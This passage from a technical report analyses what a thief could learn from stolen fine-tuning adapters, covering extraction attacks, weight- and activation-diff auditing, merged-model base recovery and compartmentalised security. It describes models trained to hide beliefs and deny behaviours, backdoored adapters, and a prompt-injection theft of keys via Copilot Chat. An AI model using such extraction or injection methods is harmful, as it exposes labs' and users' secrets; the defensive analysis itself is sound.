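Training only the head leaked by far the most on the membership test, while the large adapter leaked less than full fine-tuning. But a thief looking for the planted number would have done better with the large adapter than with the head-only model. On a set of emails, head-only training made the number easiest to find. The small adapter protected the number best on all three datasets.

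Wang and Li found nearly the opposite ranking, with much plagiarism after full fine-tuning and almost none after head-only training. Part of the difference may come from the training method, because their "head-only" training also updated the last two layers below the head.

The measures also test different things. A membership test can succeed if training made a record slightly more likely, even if the model would never write it. The planted-number test supplies the words "the secret number is", so it measures only what the model predicts next. In free writing, the model would first have to produce those words itself, which it might not do even once in 1,000 samples. An untargeted test could therefore show a number as perfectly safe when a thief could find it in 42 guesses.

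For the ten-project lab, a targeted test is usually the better guide because someone who steals project 7's adapter probably knows roughly what he wants. Mireshghallah and colleagues also warn that a low score on one attack doesn't show that the model has memorized little, since a stronger attack might reveal more.

### Recovering the idea without the text

Most of these experiments test whether the model can reproduce the original words or digits verbatim. A research secret can also leak in paraphrase. If project 7 has found that a certain order of training data halves the cost of a run, a competitor only needs to learn the order and roughly how to apply it.

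A thief can learn what a document says from an adapter that was never trained on its original text. Back and colleagues trained adapters on machine-learning papers, and those trained only on generated questions and answers explained the papers better than those trained on the original text, averaging 5.4 against 4.6 on Qwen3-8B. The gap was wider on Llama-3.1-8B.

The better adapters had never trained on the papers' own text, so prompting them to recite a paper would probably recover little or none of it. If a lab trained an adapter on questions and answers made from its secret documents, then checked only for copied sentences, it could approve an adapter that explained the secrets well in other words.

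A thief might do worse than these scores suggest. Back and colleagues drew their questions from the papers, and a good question often contains part of the answer. A thief who doesn't know that project 7 has a third training stage can't ask why that stage uses a smaller batch. He can ask what the stages are and follow up on the reply, but no published experiment has measured how much an outsider could learn this way.

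An adapter can also reveal a rule that never appears in its training data. Xu and colleagues trained adapters on 500 examples of the formula f(x, y) = 3x + 5y + 7, each showing only the inputs and the answer. With ordinary training at rank 4, the model got 99% of the training examples right and 46% of unseen ones. A thief who knew that the formula was linear could work out all three constants from three suitable correct answers.

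Real research rules are rarely this simple, but a thief could still ask an adapted model to choose settings for many different training runs and look for the pattern in its choices. If he recovered the rule this way, neither an exact-match test nor a similarity score would detect it.

### What makes a secret easier to recover

Repeating a passage in the training data usually makes it easier for a thief to recover, but the effect depends on the adapter. In tests by Bossy and colleagues, rank-64 adapters were about 70 times as likely to exactly reproduce a passage that appeared ten times per training pass as one that appeared once. At rank 4, repetition made almost no difference. In a separate test on the same 3-billion-weight model, including records three times did not increase near matches for LoRA.

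Each pass through the training data also repeats every record. Bossy et al. and Mireshghallah et al. both found that memorization kept rising after the models had stopped improving on unseen data. A lab that trains past that point makes the records easier to extract without making the adapter better at general tasks. It may still have a reason to continue if its agents need to recall the records themselves.

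A higher-rank adapter can store more information, and in both the phone-book and medical-record experiments, more text became recoverable as rank increased. Neither experiment identified a safe rank that would apply to other models or training settings. The measurements of planted secrets in bits show that even a small adapter can hold a short secret.

Larger base models also tend to leak more. Bossy and colleagues tested LoRA and full fine-tuning on Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion weights, using lawsuit summaries, financial questions and medical records. The table gives their BLEU-based memorization scores, which range from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

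| Training data | 3B, full fine-tuning | 3B, LoRA | 70B, full fine-tuning | 70B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit summaries | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Financial questions | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Medical records, without repetition | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

LoRA leaked less than full fine-tuning in every case, but its advantage was smaller on the larger model. For financial questions, full fine-tuning leaked almost five times as much as LoRA on the smaller model and 1.1 times as much on the larger one. LoRA's advantage against membership inference shrank similarly as GPT-2 and Llama models got larger. The leakage comparison covers only two model sizes, though, and at the same rank an adapter on the larger model has more weights, so model size may not be the whole cause.

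Bossy and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's small size explains why Wang and Li found almost no memorization with LoRA. Size can't be the full explanation, because the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights, and Bossy and colleagues still measured some memorization in a LoRA-tuned Llama model with about 1 billion. The difference in prompts probably matters too. None of these experiments used a frontier model, but the trend gives little reason to expect less leakage from an adapter on one.

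The medical-record experiment gives the clearest evidence on how an attacker's prior knowledge affects recovery. The experimenters kept the 50 target tokens the same and varied only how much of the preceding text the attacker supplied, and longer prompts recovered more. The attacker may need to know very little, since a name was enough to recover almost the whole number in the ID-number experiment.

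A former engineer who steals project 7's adapter might remember the names of experiments, the layout of configuration files and the opening lines of internal reports, all of which would make good prompts. An outsider might know only the adapter's general subject, but could try letting the model write freely about it, collecting any unfamiliar names, and then asking about each one.

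## What can a thief learn by comparing the adapted model with its base?

A thief who has an adapter and its base model can often work out the subject of the training data, even if he knows nothing about the project. In one set of tests, an AI agent that compared fine-tuned models with their bases identified the broad subject for 91% of them. It recovered much less of the detail, and no comparison method has yet recovered an original training document.

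The targeted attacks that recover the most text require a thief to know roughly what to ask, and comparing the two models can help him find out. The adapted model also contains the base model's general knowledge of subjects such as cookery, law and chemistry, so a thief who only talks to it can't easily tell which of its knowledge is secret. But an adapter contains only the weight difference, so any change in the model's behaviour when he switches the adapter on comes from the secret training.

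Most methods for reading such differences come from research on auditing, which tries to find hidden behaviour in a fine-tuned model using its weights and those of its base, but not the training data. A thief with both sets of weights is in the same position, so improvements in auditing tools also help him.

### Reading the subject from unrelated text

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, known as an activation. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare these activations in four steps:

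1. Run 10,000 samples of ordinary text through both models, and record the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens of each sample.
2. Subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences at each of the five positions.
3. Translate each average into words. One way is to insert it into a prompt that leads the model to repeat a token, and see which tokens the model predicts.
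4. Add a multiple of the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated requests, which steers its answers towards the training subject.

The samples are unrelated to the training data, but averaging cancels much of what is particular to each sample and leaves what fine-tuning added to all of them. For a 7-billion-weight Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the experimenters asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks.

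They tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, on subjects such as cake baking. Six had learned to give harmful advice, six to play a game in which they hid a word, and one to love cats. GPT-5 acted as the investigator. It received the tokens and the steered answers, and could send a few prompts to both models before describing the purpose of the training. Another AI model graded the description from 1 to 5. For the false-fact models, a grade of 2 required the right subject, and higher grades required particular facts, such as the claim that cakes should bake at 450 degrees.

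| What the investigator had | Prompts allowed | Models with grade 2 or more | Models with grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An investigator who had the differences but never questioned the models did far better than one who asked 50 questions without the differences. Even with the differences and five prompts, the investigator described fewer than a third of the models in detail (last column).

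Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, found a simpler comparison that works better. It uses logits, the scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. For a text x and a possible next token v, they calculate

Δ_v(x) = logit_adapted(v | x) − logit_base(v | x)

They do this at 30 positions in each of about 1,000 web texts, list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and count how often each token makes the list. The most frequent tokens indicate the training subject.

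One test of this comparison used a 70-billion-weight Llama model that other researchers had given 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and had then trained to hide them. (A reward model scores another model's answers during training.) The comparison still turned up tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate" was near the top because one of the false beliefs was that recipes score better if they include chocolate. The tokens also depended on the text used. Multilingual text brought out colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and mathematics problems brought out "odds". A thief who suspects that project 7 concerns data cleaning could therefore run the comparison on texts about data cleaning and see which words rise.

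A single word can reveal a secret's topic without revealing the secret. A thief who recovers "chocolate" can tell that training had something to do with chocolate, but not what the model learned about it.

The thief may not need to run the adapted model. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) took the main directions in the weight difference and used the base model to translate them into tokens. On a 4-billion-weight Qwen model, a word naming the hidden behaviour was among the first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. The experimenters knew which word to look for, but a thief would have to recognise it in the list. A more elaborate method also seems to work. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) isolated the internal features responsible for the trained behaviour in all ten of their test models.

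### Making the model describe its own training

A thief would learn more from a sentence than from a list of words. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) train a second adapter, an interpreter, that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. The method, diff interpretation tuning, works as follows:

1. Choose thousands of topics and train a small adapter on each, so that the right description of every adapter is known.
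2. Attach the interpreter to the base model together with one of these practice adapters, and ask "What topic have you been trained on?"
3. Train only the interpreter, switching between practice adapters, until the model names the right topic for each.
4. Attach the finished interpreter together with an unfamiliar adapter and ask the same question.

In the first test, each adapter made the model bring up its topic only if the user's message began with a particular code. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 such adapters, trained the interpreter on all but 100, and tested it on the remaining 100.

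In the second test, each adapter learned from 100 invented news stories about a single event, such as a dragon boat race in Vancouver, and the interpreter had to supply the headline. No single sentence in the stories stated the headline, so the model had to summarise what it had learned from many documents. An AI judge scored the answers in both tests from 1 to 5.

| Interpreter | Hidden topics, Qwen3-4B | News headlines, Qwen3-4B | Hidden topics, Gemma3-4B | News headlines, Gemma3-4B |
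|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| Trained on news headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 | 1.16 | 4.56 |
| None (question only) | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

An interpreter trained for the right task was very accurate, and one trained for the other task was almost useless. A thief who wanted a summary of project 7 would therefore need practice adapters trained on similar projects. He has the base model, so he could train small adapters on thousands of invented research projects. He couldn't check how closely these resembled the real one, and nobody has tried this with real research.

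Goel and colleagues also trained an interpreter to report the three-digit code that activated each hidden topic. It got none of the 100 codes right on any of the five models they tried. They suggest that a model may recognise a code without being able to state it, much as a program can check a password against a scrambled copy.

This failure doesn't assure a lab that a number is safe in an adapter trained to write it. The codes appeared only in users' messages, so the adapters learned to respond to them but not to write them. Nearly every digit could be recovered from the adapters that Segal and colleagues trained to write ID numbers.

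In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the approach work on less familiar models. They trained the interpreter on hundreds of fine-tuned versions of a 70-billion-weight Llama model, covering six kinds of behaviour. They then tested it on 56 models that had been trained to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it. An investigator with the interpreter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. It had ten guesses per model, and one correct guess counted as success.

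Answers from the model with 52 false beliefs revealed 16 of them with the interpreter and 2 without it. But the answers never included the aim that connected the beliefs, which was to get high scores from reward models. A thief might likewise learn several of project 7's unusual settings without learning the idea that explains them.

The interpreter also worked better on larger models. Its accuracy on held-out behaviours rose from 38% on a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to 77% on one with 14 billion. If that trend continues, the interpreter could work even better on adapters for frontier models, but Shenoy and colleagues tested no model with more than 70 billion weights.

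### Finding public text that has the same effect

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, start from the weights and look for public text that would have changed them in a similar way. If θ_base and θ_adapted are the two models' weights and ℓ(x; θ_base) is the base model's loss on text x, a small training step on x moves the weights in the direction

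g(x) = −∇ℓ(x; θ_base)

Their method, SELECT, looks for a set of texts B that makes the following sum as large as possible:

Σ g(x) · (θ_adapted − θ_base), added up over every x in B

The sum is large when training on those texts would push the weights in the same direction as the secret training did. Picking the texts with the highest individual scores tends to produce many near-duplicates, so SELECT adds texts one at a time, accounting for those already chosen. It also repeats the calculation at several blends of the base and adapted models, which stand in for the unseen stages of training.

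The main experiment used a GPT-2 model with 355 million weights, fine-tuned to sort texts into categories. SELECT picked 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and the fine-tuned model assigned each a category. The experimenters then trained a fresh model on the chosen passages and measured its accuracy.

| Task | Random passages | Passages chosen by SELECT | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
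| Types of encyclopedia entry (DBPedia) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Positive or negative film reviews (IMDB) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

The news result is impressive, since none of the passages came from the training data. But a thief who can run the adapted model already has the skill that this experiment recreates. He would care more about whether the chosen passages reveal what the secret documents say, and the evidence for that is much weaker. SELECT's choices were useful substitutes for the real news data, but they were hardly closer to it in meaning than random passages were. Their distance in meaning from the real data was 1.07, compared with 1.11 for random passages and about 0.69 when real examples replaced all the choices.

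The method also depends on having suitable text to search. On the news task, accuracy fell to 36% when SELECT had only film reviews to choose from. When the pool included the real training data, results improved as that data's share of the pool grew. A thief might therefore be able to find published papers that the lab had used, but Project 7's own logs and memos aren't in any public collection. To save computation, SELECT calculates gradients only for the model's last layer. A LoRA adapter may leave that layer unchanged, so a thief might have to modify the method first.

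### Estimating the mix of subjects

A related method estimates what share of the training data came from each of several subjects. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, first create 15 intermediate models between the base and the fine-tuned one. In the simplest version, each is a weighted average:

θ_t = (1 − α_t) θ_base + α_t θ_adapted, with α_t between 0 and 1

They then take sample texts from each candidate subject and measure how strongly a training step on each text would move the intermediate model towards the fine-tuned one. Subjects that made up more of the training data should score higher. They convert the subjects' average scores into shares of the training data, using either a fixed formula or a small neural network trained on models whose training mixtures are known.

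The experiments used BERT and the smallest GPT-2, both tiny by current standards, and four text collections with 3 to 10 categories each. For every collection, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 40 mixtures. With the neural network, WARP's estimate of each category's share was off by an average of 4.6 percentage points on BERT and 10.4 on GPT-2. Estimates based on membership inference were off by 6.3 and 14.1 points, and guessing equal shares was off by 15.4.

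These averages make WARP look more dependable than it was. Membership inference gave a better estimate than WARP in four of the eight combinations of model and collection, including both models on the collection with ten categories.

A thief could use WARP to extend the idea of testing an adapter on papers about five rival training methods. He might learn that most of project 7's data concerned the third method and a little concerned the fifth, and infer something about the lab's priorities. With errors of ten points, he could probably identify a dominant subject but not rank the minor ones. He would also have to guess the list of subjects. In the experiments, the sample texts came from the same collections as the training data, whereas a thief would have to use published papers in place of internal notes. Huang and colleagues have not yet tested WARP on large language models.

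### From the subject to the secret

With these methods, a thief can recover the general subject, some of its vocabulary, perhaps a one-sentence summary, and a rough idea of what kinds of text the lab used, but not a document, an exact setting or a password.

Knowing the subject may still be enough for an outsider to ask targeted questions. If the comparison for project 7 turns up words about ordering training data, he can ask the adapted model how it would order the data for a new run.

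In the experiment by Minder and colleagues, letting the investigator send five prompts raised the share of models it described in detail from 24% to 30%. A thief with his own copy could send millions. No published experiment has measured how much more an investigator would learn with many more prompts.

### Does training on a single project make an adapter easier to read?

A thief could probably learn the subject of the training data by comparing the two models, though the evidence comes from training data much narrower than a real project's. Minder and colleagues think that the readable traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by favouring cakes whatever the input. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference between the two models' activations and replaced it with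 the base model's. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the training documents. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary web text, which suggests that the constant bias helped only on the narrow data.

They also made the data less narrow by adding ordinary web documents to 40,000 documents about false facts. Adding one web document for every ten false-fact documents clearly weakened the traces. With equal numbers of each, the investigator's average grade was no longer above 2 in any setting. One of the three models also learned the false facts noticeably less well, so weaker learning may explain part of the improvement for that model.

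A thief seems to learn less from the comparison when the training was broader. General chat training left little or no trace, and training on a whole field left a weaker but still partly readable trace. When the experimenters compared some of the false-fact models with versions from before chat training, the false facts still stood out, even though the difference also included all of the chat training.

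Later studies suggest that dilution hides less than these results imply. Kocher and colleagues tested cake-baking models trained with up to two web documents for every cake document. Their method found more relevant tokens than the older one at every ratio, and investigators who used it got better grades. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that words such as "Cooking" and "Ingredient" were still readable from a cake-baking model's activations, and that mixing in chat data did not make those activations look any more natural. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) used several methods to train the same quirks into small models, with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, and found that the training method also strongly affected how readable a model was.

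A compartment adapter would probably fall between the cake-baking models and those trained on a whole field. Project 7's code, logs and memos are more varied than thousands of invented documents repeating the same few claims, but they share names, aims and vocabulary. A thief could probably work out the project's subject from the adapter, though nobody has measured how easily this can be done for a real project.

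It is also unclear whether training one adapter on all ten projects would hide their subjects. The dilution experiments added harmless web text, whereas here the added text would come from nine other secret projects. Kocher and colleagues examined a model trained on false facts about both cake baking and comments in Python code. They grouped tokens that tended to rise together, which largely separated the two subjects, and a further group reflected the capitalised headings in the training documents. This was only one model, and its two subjects were very different. Ten AI research projects would share much of their vocabulary, so a thief might find them harder to tell apart, though he could still learn that the adapter was about AI research. Hiding the subject also does little to stop a thief who already knows what project 7 works on, because he can ask the model about it directly.

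## Is a stolen adapter useful without the base model?

A thief can't run a stolen adapter without its base model, and can probably learn little from the weights alone. Most methods for interpreting an adapter's weights, or for moving it to another model, need the original base or thousands of other adapters made from it. Keeping the base secret therefore removes most of a stolen adapter's immediate value, but it doesn't protect against someone who already works with the base or gets hold of it later.

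### Why an adapter needs its own base

An adapted layer computes Wx + (a/r)BAx. The stolen file contains A and B, but not the base weights W or the input x. Because x comes from the base model's earlier layers, the thief can't even calculate what the adapter would add when the model reads a particular sentence.

If a thief attaches the adapter to a different model whose matrices have other dimensions, the software will reject it. If the dimensions match, the adapter will load but probably work badly. The adapter's A matrix picks out certain directions in a layer's input and its B matrix writes to certain directions in the output, but another model may use those directions for something else. In *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025) describe this as a misalignment between the models' parameter spaces and say it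 often prevents weight changes from transferring.

None of this matters if the lab used an open base, because the thief can download it. If the lab's private base is an open model that it has trained further, the adapter might partly work on the open original, depending on how much the lab changed it.

If the base model is secret, the adapter file also reveals part of its architecture. The dimensions of the A and B matrices match the inputs and outputs of the layers they modify, so the thief learns the base model's width and, if the adapter covers every layer, its depth.

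### Reading the weights alone

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, tested whether a classifier could infer an adapter's training data from its weights, without running any language or image model. One difficulty is that different files can hold the same adapter. For any invertible r × r matrix G,

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

so two files can contain quite different numbers and have exactly the same effect. W2T (short for "weight-to-token") removes this ambiguity before training the classifier:

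1. Factor the matrices as B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A, where the columns of each Q are perpendicular and have length one, and each R is only r × r.
2. Apply singular value decomposition to the small matrix R_B R_Aᵀ. This splits BA into r components, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength.
3. Convert each component into a token, and use a small transformer to combine the tokens from all the adapted matrices into one vector.
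4. Train a classifier to predict attributes of the training data from that vector, using adapters whose training data is known.

The table gives the classifier's AUC for telling adapters with an attribute from those without it, measured on adapters held back from training.

| Collection | Base model | Training data for each adapter | Attributes predicted | Adapters | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
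| CelebA | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 21 photos of one celebrity | 40 facial attributes | 10,177 | 0.896 |
| CUB | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | One photo of a bird | 312 bird traits | 11,788 | 0.737 |
| GoEmotions | Llama-3.2-3B | One short text | 28 emotions | 20,000 | 0.613 |

The result for text is weak, although a project adapter trained on thousands of documents might be easier to classify than one trained on a single text. An earlier experiment used more text and did little better. In *Learning on LoRAs*, Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024) trained 2,000 adapters for a small Qwen2 model on science questions, each using a random subset of 19 sources. Their best classifier judged whether a source was in the training data with 62.5% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. They did better with face adapters, predicting attributes with 91% accuracy.

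Some facts about the training were much easier to infer. Putterman and colleagues predicted the language adapters' loss on held-out questions almost perfectly. For one set of image adapters, they predicted the number of training images with 73% accuracy. So a thief might learn roughly how much data project 7 had without learning what the data contained.

### Could a thief collect enough adapters?

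A W2T classifier needs thousands of labelled adapters made from the same base, or a very close relative. One trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 adapters worked almost equally well on adapters for version 1.5, but those are neighbouring versions of one model. In *Adapters as Data* (2026), Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues say that comparing adapters is meaningful because they share a base. They used 64,974 face adapters for a single image model, along with labelled examples, to find a direction in the weights along which a person gradually becomes bald. A thief could not use that collection to learn about a language model he has never seen.

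A thief can't train practice adapters for a secret base model without running it, and if he could run it, he could use the stolen adapter directly. The lab's ten project adapters are far too few to train a classifier. A lab that also fine-tunes models for customers might have thousands of adapters on the same base, and an insider could try to copy them all. At 80 megabytes each, 10,000 adapters would take more than nine days to copy out at one megabyte per second. The labels on these adapters would also describe customers' tasks, which may have little in common with AI research.

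A newer method uses a language model to answer questions about an adapter's weights. *LoRAcles* describes such readers for Qwen-3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B, trained on up to 100,000 adapters. Their answers still include made-up details and cover only the most prominent changes. *LoRAcle*, a version for a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, reliably identifies topics but can attach a fact to the wrong name, according to its model card. The reader doesn't need to run the adapted model, but it is an adapter on the same base model, so a thief without that base can't use the reader.

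### How much more he learns by running it

Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, compared reading an adapter's weights with running the adapter. They used Qwen3-8B adapters made from "skill documents", which tell an AI agent how to handle a type of task, and tried to reconstruct each document from its adapter.

Researchers read the weights by translating the adapter's main output directions into words, using the matrix that the base model uses to score possible next tokens. Of the top 40 words for an adapter, 73% appeared in its own document, compared with 11% in other documents. A retrieval system trained on 10,500 skills then found similar instructions in other documents. Writing from these clues, a model recovered 22% of the original document's key instructions.

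When the researchers instead ran the adapter in its base model, with a small trained writer on top and the same clues in the prompt, they recovered 44%. With another skill's adapter attached, they recovered 1.3%. The weights-only method, which recovered 22%, also used part of the base model, so a thief with only the adapter file would probably recover less than that.

The advantage of running the adapter depends on how the lab trained it. When Swadha and colleagues trained rank-64 adapters to recite the documents, the same kind of writer recovered about 92% of the key instructions. It recovered only 1% to 2% of the instructions from adapters trained on answers shaped by the documents but not on the documents themselves. Those adapters still gave about half the benefit of having the document in the prompt, so a thief with the base model could use the skill even if he couldn't recover the text.

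*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) reports a similar gap when an AI reviewer searched 48 tampered adapters for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. The reviewer found none from a one-page summary of the weights and 41 from a comparison of the models' outputs. The study tested only one form of summary and two adapter configurations, so a better summary might reveal more.

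### Moving the adapter to another model

Companies also want to move adapters between models, because otherwise they have to retrain every adapter when they replace the base model. A thief could use their transfer methods, but most of these require the original base model.

Some methods train a new adapter to imitate the old one. *Trans-LoRA* (Wang, 2024) does this with synthetic examples of the task and reports no loss of performance on a wide variety of tasks. *TiTok* (2025) compares the original base model's predictions with and without the adapter, then concentrates training on the tokens where the adapter matters most. Both methods require running the old adapter in its original base model.

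Other methods convert the adapter's weights directly. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) introduces ProLoRA for image generators. ProLoRA uses the old base model's weights to split the adapter's effect into parts, then maps each part onto the new model. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) aligns language models of different dimensions without training data. But *Exploring Data-Free LoRA Transferability for Video Diffusion Models* (2026) found that adapters converted with ProLoRA lost much of their original function on video generators. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) says that earlier conversion methods perform significantly worse than fine-tuning the new model directly.

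*LoRA-X* (2025) makes adapters easier to move to another base model by restricting how they can change the original one during training. This doesn't help a thief with an ordinary adapter. As *GRAFT* (2026) points out, he would have to retrain it under that restriction using the original data.

The method that Rinaldi and colleagues propose may be an exception. It keeps only the parts of the old weight change that agree in sign with gradients from the new model, so it doesn't seem to need the old base. The thief would need a new model with the same layout and some examples of the task to calculate the gradients. He might try this if he suspected that the secret base was closely related to an open model.

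These papers measure whether a skill or an image style is preserved when an adapter is transferred to a different base model. There appears to be no published test of whether a particular fact is preserved, such as the batch size in a training recipe. An adapter trained on synthetic examples can learn only the facts that appear in them. Direct conversion might preserve a general skill but lose an exact number.

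A thief who can run the adapter even briefly can simply write down what it reveals. Swadha and colleagues had an AI agent compare Qwen2.5-7B with and without an adapter trained on a text-based household game, then write a short guide. The guide raised the success rate of Llama-3.1-8B, which can't load the adapter, from 5% to 55%. Part of the gain came from teaching the model to format its commands properly, and guides by agents that studied the wrong adapter helped Qwen2.5-7B nearly as much as guides based on the right one.

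The adapter mattered more when nobody could guess what it had learned. In one test, an adapter had learned arbitrary conventions for writing software configuration files. Models given guides based on that adapter produced exactly the right file 21% of the time, while models given guides based on the wrong adapter never did. An unpublished training recipe is also hard to guess, so an adapter trained on one could be a valuable source for it.

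### Recovering a secret base from merged models

A lab can also merge an adapter into a full copy of the base, giving W′ = W + BA, with the scale included in BA. The merged model runs slightly faster, and its file no longer contains W or BA separately. But *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that someone with several models merged from the same base can recover the base weights.

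In their setting, the attacker has several merged models made from one base, but neither the base nor the separate adapters. For each adapted matrix, he proceeds as follows:

1. Average the merged matrices to get a first estimate of W.
2. Subtract the estimate from each merged matrix, and keep only the r strongest components of the difference. This gives an estimate of each adapter.
3. Subtract each adapter estimate from its merged matrix, and average the results to get a better estimate of W.
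4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

This works because the merged models share the same W and each differs from it by a low-rank matrix. The attacker needs no training data and doesn't have to run the models. If he doesn't know the ranks, he can work them out from the differences between pairs of models.

The table gives the mean squared error of the weights, averaged across layers on a logarithmic scale.

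| Base model | Merged models used | Error of a single merged model | Error after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (image classifier) | 5 | 10^−4.6 | 10^−15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | 10^−6.9 | 10^−17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 12 | 10^−8.7 | 10^−16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, preference training | 8 | 10^−9.9 | 10^−22.1 |

An error of 10^−16 means a typical weight is off by about one hundred-millionth. The recovered Mistral model gave answers very similar to the original's, and the calculation took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards. Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence. They didn't test models larger than 7 billion weights.

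If the ten-project lab kept a merged model for each project, a thief who took all ten would have about as many merged models as the Mistral experiments used. He could recover the base and subtract it from each model to get all ten weight differences. He could already run the merged models, so the base would be most useful for running other adapters he had stolen as separate files. If he had one merged model and the file of the adapter inside it, he could subtract the adapter's weight changes from the model to get W. A lab that sends merged models to partners may therefore be giving away its secret base.

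### How much protection does a secret base give?

Keeping the base model secret gives good protection against an outsider who gets only an adapter file. To try any attack that involves running the adapted model, the outsider would also have to steal the base model, which could take weeks under an egress limit.

A thief can keep the adapter until he gets the base model. The lab might publish the base after replacing it, or someone else might leak it. The delay still helps if project 7's technique is obsolete by then. But if he stole the base himself, he could run every adapter he had already taken from the lab and any he stole later.

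An insider may not have to steal the base model. Suppose an engineer has no clearance for project 7 but can load adapters on the lab's servers. If he gets the project 7 adapter, he can run it there, ask about the recipe, and leave with a few pages of notes. Many of the lab's staff and agents may have this kind of access, because the base contains no project secrets and all ten projects use it.

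## Does splitting secrets among adapters raise or lower the value of one theft?

Splitting secrets among adapters lowers the value of one theft, because each file holds only one project's secrets. But it lowers the lab's expected loss only if each adapter is harder to steal than a single combined store would be. If all the adapters are on one server, a thief who breaks into it may get every project's secrets.

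### Four ways to give agents the secrets

The ten-project lab can train a full model on all ten projects' documents, a single adapter on all of them, or a separate adapter for each project. It can also train nothing and let agents fetch documents from a store that checks each agent's clearance.

To compare these options, suppose the secrets are worth 100 in total, or 10 per project, and that a trained file is worth as much to a thief as the documents it was trained on. Suppose also that each project has a million tokens of text, at four bytes per token. The table shows what a thief gets by taking one file, or one project's documents, when the base model has 7 billion weights and the adapters have rank 16.

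| Arrangement | Size of what he takes | Value | Value per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model trained on everything | 14 GB | 100 | 7 |
| One adapter trained on everything | 80 MB | 100 | 1,250 |
| One adapter per project | 80 MB | 10 | 125 |
| No training, documents fetched when needed | 4 MB | 10 | 2,500 |

A project adapter is worth over 17 times as much per gigabyte as the full model. This concentration comes from using adapters rather than from splitting the secrets among them, since a single adapter of the same size trained on all ten projects would be worth ten times as much per gigabyte as a project adapter. If the lab gave the combined adapter ten times the rank to fit all ten projects, it would take up 800 megabytes and have the same value per gigabyte as the project adapters. The documents have the highest value per gigabyte, because a project's text can take up much less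 space than an adapter trained on it.

Even without a theft, a combined model or adapter can disclose one project's secrets to people working on another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how a coding assistant trained on an organisation's whole codebase can similarly suggest code from repositories that the user isn't allowed to open. Separate adapters prevent this as long as the system loads only the one the user is permitted to use.

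Fetching documents exposes an AI system to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the system reads. The same RAND report cites a 2025 demonstration in which researchers used prompt injection to extract source code and access keys from private repositories through GitHub Copilot Chat. A clearance check would limit such an attack to the documents that the hijacked agent could open.

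### Why RAND recommends compartments

In a July 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartments the central principle for protecting algorithmic insights. A lab can't guard every scattered copy of an insight equally well, so it should limit how much a thief learns from any one of them. They call the damage from a single compromise its "blast radius". A thief who gets into one compartment would learn some of the lab's techniques, but not enough to reproduce everything its models can do.

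An appendix illustrates this with a fictional lab. One team, code-named ALPINE, has a training recipe that needs much less computing power than competitors' do. A researcher on another team, SUMMIT, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the training data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues follow her request through five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last.

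| Security level | What the researcher gets | What a thief gets from her account or her team's systems |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | The full recipe, pasted into a chat channel that dozens of people can read | The full recipe |
| 1 | Access to the recipe in a repository open to every employee | The full recipe, and other teams' secrets |
| 2 | A summary, after a manager asks for it | Her own team's material and the summary |
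| 3 | An edited summary, sent through a monitored channel | The same, with a risk of setting off an alert if he requests material from several compartments |
| 4 | An edited summary marked as hers, after two people approve it | No ALPINE files, even if he controls every SUMMIT server, because ALPINE uses separate encryption keys |
| 5 | An edited summary, carried by hand between isolated buildings | No ALPINE files, and no network connection through which to reach them |

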